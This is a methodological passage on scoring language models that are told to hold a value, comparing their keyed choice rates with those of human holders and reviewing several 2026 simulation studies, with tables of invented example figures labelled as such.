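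A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a simulation has done as well as possible, because retest agreement is not a ceiling. On yes-or-no questions, participants repeated 88.4% of their answers, so by the earlier formula a perfect predictor might reach anything up to about 94%. Averages of ratios can also be misleading. In one exploratory analysis of 100 people, the simulations' answers to numerical questions correlated .85 with participants' answers, while participants' own two sets of answers correlated .98. Yet the average normalized correlation was 1.10, probably because the division was done person by person, and the ratio becomes very large for anyone whose two sets of answers barely correlate.

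The Spearman correction described earlier is a better method for correlations. On survey questions with ordered answers, the best simulations correlated .64 with participants, whose retest correlation was .76. Dividing .64 by .76 would give .84, but the Spearman correction gives .74. Park and colleagues point out that no such correction exists for accuracy. For 200 participants, they also asked the simulations for probabilities and graded those probabilities with the Brier score, which avoids the problem.

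The benchmark comes only from people who completed the second session, and 406 of the 1,458 people the researchers contacted again did not. The simulations were about 4 points less accurate for those who dropped out, who had also done worse on questions that checked whether they understood the games. They might well have been less consistent than the people who stayed, which would make the 79.5% slightly too high for the whole group.

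Dividing the scores for the Saturday dilemma by the holders' 88% retest agreement would not fix them. It turns 70%, 58% and 50% into 0.80, 0.66 and 0.57, and the model that always helps still ranks first. Comparing that model's 70% with the 70% anyone could get by always guessing "help" is more informative, because it shows that the model does no better than that guess. High accuracy for individuals also does not show that a set of simulations matches the population. Park and colleagues warn that simulations can predict each person's answers well and still vary less than people do.

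### What to report

The report on an item should name the target first, because a reader cannot judge a keyed rate of 100% without knowing it. It should then give the model's results beside the people's, as in this example for the Saturday dilemma. All figures are invented, and the intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Result | Interval | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders who choose the key | 70% | 64–76% | 200 people |
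| Comparison group who choose the key | 50% | 43–57% | 200 people |
| Holders who say the value requires the key | 90% | 86–94% | 200 people |
| Holders' retest agreement (58% expected if all answer at random with these odds) | 88% | 83–93% | 200 people |
| Unsteered model's keyed rate | 50% | 40–60% | 100 runs |
| Steered model's keyed rate | 100% | 96–100% | 100 runs |

The steered model's interval needs a different formula from the others because the usual standard error is zero when every run gives the same answer, which would suggest that the model could never choose otherwise. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages offer, gives 96% to 100%.

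Four of these rows, the two human and the two model keyed rates, are enough to calculate all four scores. If a developer publishes these four rates, readers with another target in mind can calculate the score they need.

When a whole test is scored, results on split items need to be reported separately. Suppose a test has 12 items on which 92% of holders choose the key and 8 split items on which 65% do. Overall, holders choose the key 81% of the time. The models below are also invented, and each chooses the key at the same rate on every item of a given kind.

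| | 12 near-unanimous items | 8 split items | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 92% | 65% | 81% |
| Model that always chooses the key | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model that matches holders on each item | 92% | 65% | 81% |
| Model with the same rate on every item | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The last two models match the holders equally well on the total. But the model that rejects the key at the same rate on every kind of item does so on 19% of near-unanimous items, where only 8% of holders do. That counts against it whichever target the developer has chosen, because an ideal adherent, a typical holder and the population would all choose the key there nearly every time. The targets call for different choices only on the split items, so a reader needs to know the developer's target to interpret the results on those items.

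Intervals for a whole test should account for each person answering many items. The researcher can sample people at random with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, then recalculate the results and repeat this about a thousand times. Treating 200 people's answers to 20 items as 4,000 separate people would make the intervals far too narrow. The report should also give the model's version, the full prompt, the temperature, the date, and the keyed rate under each order of the options. Companies can change a model without changing its name, so a rerun a year later may give different results for that reason alone.

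## How steered models compare with human holders

To tell whether a steered model's score is too high, a researcher needs the keyed rates of both the model and the holders on the same items. None of the studies below reports both, but they allow rough estimates, most of which suggest that a model told to hold a value acts on it more consistently than people who hold it.

### VALACT-15K

*Knowing But Not Doing* introduced a test called VALACT-15K in January 2026. Its 3,000 scenarios come from Reddit posts that ask for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions per scenario, one for each of Schwartz's values, and the researchers divided the twenty actions into five four-option questions, making 15,000 questions in total. In one scenario, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend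 without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about what the parents had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or remind the ex-partner of the family's traditions.

Two experts picked out the action for a named value with an average accuracy of 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. So the labels are easy to recognize, but the researchers report no known-groups check.

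The researchers gave the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. Newer models have since superseded all ten. They also recruited 55 people in the United States and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. Each person saw five scenarios twice within a single session of about two hours, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Random clicking would produce the same answer 25% of the time.

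The models were nearly identical in how often they chose the actions for each value, with correlations of .99 to 1.00 between any two models. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98. Some of this variation among people is sampling error, because each value appeared in only about 43 of a person's questions, so the rate at which someone chose it could easily be off by 10 points. The models' rates are based on thousands of questions per value.

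The average of the 47 people's choices correlated .99 with the models' choices. This high correlation may reflect how good or bad the options are more than what people and models value. Insisting on one's rights as a parent is poor advice in most families, so people and models will tend to avoid that option whatever they value.

### What the correlation of .41 shows

*Knowing But Not Doing* reports a correlation of .41 between what people said they valued on the PVQ and what they chose in the scenarios. The average correlation for the models was .32. The researchers conclude that people and models both have a "knowledge-action gap".

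The correlation of .41 appears to be between the 47 people's average PVQ score for each of the ten values and how often, on average, they chose that value's actions. It is therefore based on ten data points, not 47, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.30 to .83. That is too wide to show whether the link is weak or strong, or whether people differ from models.

It also provides almost no information about individuals. Suppose everybody chooses the benevolent action in 45% of the questions that offer one, whatever their PVQ score. If benevolence also has the highest average rating of the ten values, the two lists of averages will tend to agree, even though a person's benevolence score doesn't predict how often they choose the benevolent action. Conversely, benevolent people might choose the benevolent action far more often than others, while the averages disagree because the machine-written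 actions for some popular value are unattractive.

To test the link in individuals, a researcher would take one value at a time and correlate the 47 people's scores with their choice rates. There are probably enough data for this. Under the assumptions used earlier for adding weak items together, about forty questions per value should bring the correlation to around .57, and with 47 people the confidence interval would run from about .34 to .74. The researchers could also report how often the 16 or so people who scored highest on benevolence chose the benevolent action. That would be a keyed rate for human holders, which the paper doesn't give. According to the paper, the raw results are public, so somebody else could calculate this rate if those results include each participant's answers.

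The wording of the question may also have weakened the link. The prompts asked models for the "most appropriate" or "best" action, which is closer to "What should a person do?" than to "What would you do?" If the participants answered the same question, some may have chosen actions they would recommend but not take themselves.

### Models told to be a person with the value

The researchers also ran a steering experiment on four of the models (the versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek). When asked which action best reflected a named value, the models matched the label 88.7% of the time, and about 83.5% of the time for benevolence and achievement. The researchers then told the models to be a person who strongly holds the value. A model's average agreement with the labels across values fell by up to 3.9 points, and its agreement on a single value fell by up to 6.6 points. Gemini had the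 largest drops.

The researchers call this fall "role-play resistance" and treat it as a failure, which it is if the model should act like an ideal adherent. But people who value benevolence don't always choose the benevolent action, so a model that chooses it slightly less often may have become more like them. The fall could also be plain error. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because no people did the same task.

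The two instructions were also very similar. All five versions of the role-play prompt told the model to base its choice on the value, and one also told it to ignore general ethics, personal opinion and social norms, which no real holder is instructed to do when making a decision.

We can roughly estimate how human holders would have done. If people in general choose the benevolent action 40% of the time when it is one of the four options, the earlier formula gives these keyed rates for the most benevolent third.

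| Correlation between benevolence and a single choice | Keyed rate of the most benevolent third |
|---|---|
| .2, the planning figure | 51% |
| .38, as in Schwartz's money game | 60% |
| .7 | 77% |

When told to be benevolent people, the four models must have averaged at least about 77%, since they started near 83.5% and no reported drop exceeded 6.6 points. People would match that only if benevolence predicted single choices far better than it did in the money game. But the estimate depends heavily on the 40%. If people in general chose the benevolent action 55% of the time, a correlation of .38 would put the most benevolent third at 76%, and the models would hardly exceed them.

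Stronger instructions have stronger effects. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose decisions were "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", using each of ten values in turn. GPT-4o then rated how strongly the answers expressed every value. The assigned value ranked first in all 20 cases. In two of those cases it had also ranked first without the instruction, but power had ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max.

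A person governed by one principle would be unusual. In the money game, even people who held benevolence often followed a rival value. The instruction therefore describes an ideal adherent, and the result shows that the two models could approximate one. Newer versions have replaced both models, and the study didn't repeat this test on them. It did assign ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max, roles with a stake in a dispute, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, arguing for the value raised its rating relative to a neutral prompt, and arguing against it lowered the rating. No human holders of the values answered the same dilemmas.

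### Matching the pattern of human correlations

Another approach is to test whether steered models reproduce the many correlations psychologists have published between people's values and their behavior. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) did this in *Teaching Values to Machines* with seven models: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-235B. Flan-T5, Mixtral, Llama 3 and Qwen3 have all had successors.

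Each prompt assigned a model one dominant value, rather than a full value profile, and described that value in a sentence. Under the benevolence prompt, for example, the model had to imagine being a person who "greatly values benevolence" and cares for the welfare of people they are in frequent contact with. The model then answered the 40-question PVQ and five questionnaires about behavior and personality, 100 times for each prompt.

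To build a simulated population, the researchers mixed the answers in proportion to how often each value is dominant among real people. One survey had found that 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the researchers used the unsteered model's answers to represent this group. They then calculated how strongly each of the ten values correlated with each behavior in this population, and compared these correlations with the published human ones. A score of 1 would mean that the two sets of correlations rise and fall together perfectly.

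| Behavior | People who supplied the human correlations | Average score of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it away in a game | 46 Israeli business students | .78 |
| Everyday behavior | 1,857 people in four countries | .73 |
| Personality traits | 246 Israeli psychology students | .64 |
| Donating to nine kinds of cause | 276 Australians and 1,042 Americans | .45 |
| Helping, sharing and caring for others | 340 and 245 young Italians | .39 |

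So the steered models get the general pattern right, though less well for helping and sharing, the behavior closest to the Saturday dilemma.

Yehudai and colleagues also tried showing the model a completed PVQ. The answers on it came from a model given the one-sentence description, not from a person.

| Model | Description of the value | Description and completed PVQ | Completed PVQ only |
|---|---|---|---|
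| Average of all seven | .59 | .56 | .42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .66 | .68 | .68 |
| Llama-3-70B | .63 | .66 | .61 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | .62 | .56 | .18 |
| Qwen3-235B | .56 | .41 | .17 |

Some models could apparently infer a value from questionnaire answers about as well as from a description, while others could barely infer it from the answers. The figures for Qwen3-235B are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives its average with the description alone as .68, not .56. The paper's significance tests are also of little help, because they treat 100 resamples of the simulated answers as if they were independent data, and with enough resamples almost any score above zero would look significant.

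The main limitation is that the score ignores how strong the correlations are. Suppose that in people, giving money away correlates .3 with benevolence, .1 with conformity and −.2 with power, and that in the simulated population the correlations are .9, .3 and −.6. The score would be a perfect 1, although benevolence explains nine times as much of the variation in the simulated population as it does in people. A population in which every benevolent member gives and every power-seeker keeps the money could therefore score very well. These results support using steered models to guess which values favor a behavior, but they can't show whether the models act on a value as often as people do.

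### Stronger links than in people

The best evidence on strength comes from Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to a model. Each description gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their actual answers to the 21 PVQ questions. The model then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change, and the researchers compared its answers with the real person's.

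In the table, 1 stands for the total variance of people's answers to the same questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Predictable from the whole description | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Predictable from the PVQ answers | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Not predictable from the description | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Values accounted for more than four times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. Unreliable human answers cannot explain this difference. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers would have to be noise for the whole description to predict their answers as well as it predicts GPT-5-mini's.

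Suppose that values predict choices on a two-option value-decision item as strongly as they predict these answers, and that each population splits evenly overall. By the earlier formula, in the third of each population whose values most favor the key, about 65% of the people would choose the key, compared with 83% of Gemini's imitations and about 90% of GPT-5-mini's.

The effect was largest where a PVQ answer closely resembled the question. One question was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important things for children to learn. A single PVQ answer, about doing what one is told and following rules, produced more than three times as much variance in GPT-5-mini's answers to it as the entire description explained in people's answers. Value-decision tests can have the same problem, because a prompt that tells a model to care for the people close to it almost tells it to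 help the friend.

The models followed the description closely, but they were not good at imitating particular people. Their answers correlated .28 (Gemini) and .26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person described. An ordinary regression trained on human answers reached .44 using the same information. The models relied on the right kind of fact but gave it far too much weight.

Both models now have successors, and the study has other limits. Its questions were about attitudes, which people can state without giving anything up. The PVQ answers always came last in the description, right before the question, which may have increased their influence. The descriptions also covered whole profiles, so the study doesn't show what happens when a prompt names a single value.

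### Variety within groups and between them

Findings seem mixed on whether steered models vary less than people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated versions of individuals varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the European data, however, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on 6 of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on 2.

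The two findings are compatible. Models tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and shrink the differences within them, so total variety goes up or down depending on which effect is larger. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tested versions of Claude and Llama, gives a clear example of the first effect. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among the models' simulated Americans.

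Newer models show both effects. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, described American survey respondents to Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does in people's answers. Within each party, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 41% to 91% of the human figure. GPT-6.1-Sol, tested in October 2026, was the most extreme on both measures. Part of its extra consistency may come from the format, because it answered all of a respondent's questions together, while the other two models answered them separately.

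For a test of benevolence, variation among holders matters most. If 70% of human holders help with the move, nearly all the simulated holders will help when a model reduces this variation.

Bang and colleagues show why raising the temperature is a poor way to restore the 30%. Higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes and invented life stories all made the simulated people's opinions less tightly linked, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. On the survey that people had answered twice, ten days apart, these methods left Qwen's retest reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level.

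Their own method instead gives each simulated person stable differences by adding to the description their level of interest in politics, how important six of Schwartz's values are to them, and some issues on which they disagree with their party. The researchers also adjust the answers to match the survey's published totals. With Qwen on the same survey, correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were then 1.10 times as strong as in people, down from 1.73 times, and retest reliability was 95% of the human level.

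So exaggeration is not inevitable. But the adjustment needs human answers to the same questions, which someone building a value-decision test would have to collect first. The method also assigned values to the simulated people at random, so the study can't show whether those values influence their answers as much as real people's values do.

### Whether a high score exceeds the holders' rate

If a model told to hold one value chooses the key nearly every time on a split item, it is probably choosing it more often than people who hold that value. The VALACT-15K estimate and the European survey both suggest this, and the survey measured the strength of the link directly. But no study has confirmed it by giving the same decisions to a steered model and a group of people measured as holding the value. The studies that found close matches compared averages or patterns of correlations, which a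 model can match while exaggerating every individual choice.

Steered models can also fall short. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to value benevolence, it scored barely higher on benevolence than the unsteered model. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Koreans often reversed differences between demographic groups that a real survey had found. Across 110 comparisons, the simulated groups differed in the same direction as the real ones in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51. Yet on six of the eight questions, at least one simulated group was close to 0% or 100%, so near-unanimous answers from a model are not evidence that it is right.

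A model may also have a default answer that steering hardly changes. In the European survey, 33% of respondents said they were "quite interested" in politics, but Gemini gave that answer for 80% of respondents and GPT-5-mini for 89%. On this question, the description influenced the models less than it influences people. Something similar could happen with the Saturday dilemma if the kind answer is a model's strong default. When steered toward benevolence, the model would help more often than people who hold benevolence, and when steered toward achievement, it might still help more often than people who hold achievement.

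Both errors can occur in one test and cancel out in the total, so a researcher should compare the model with holders on each item.
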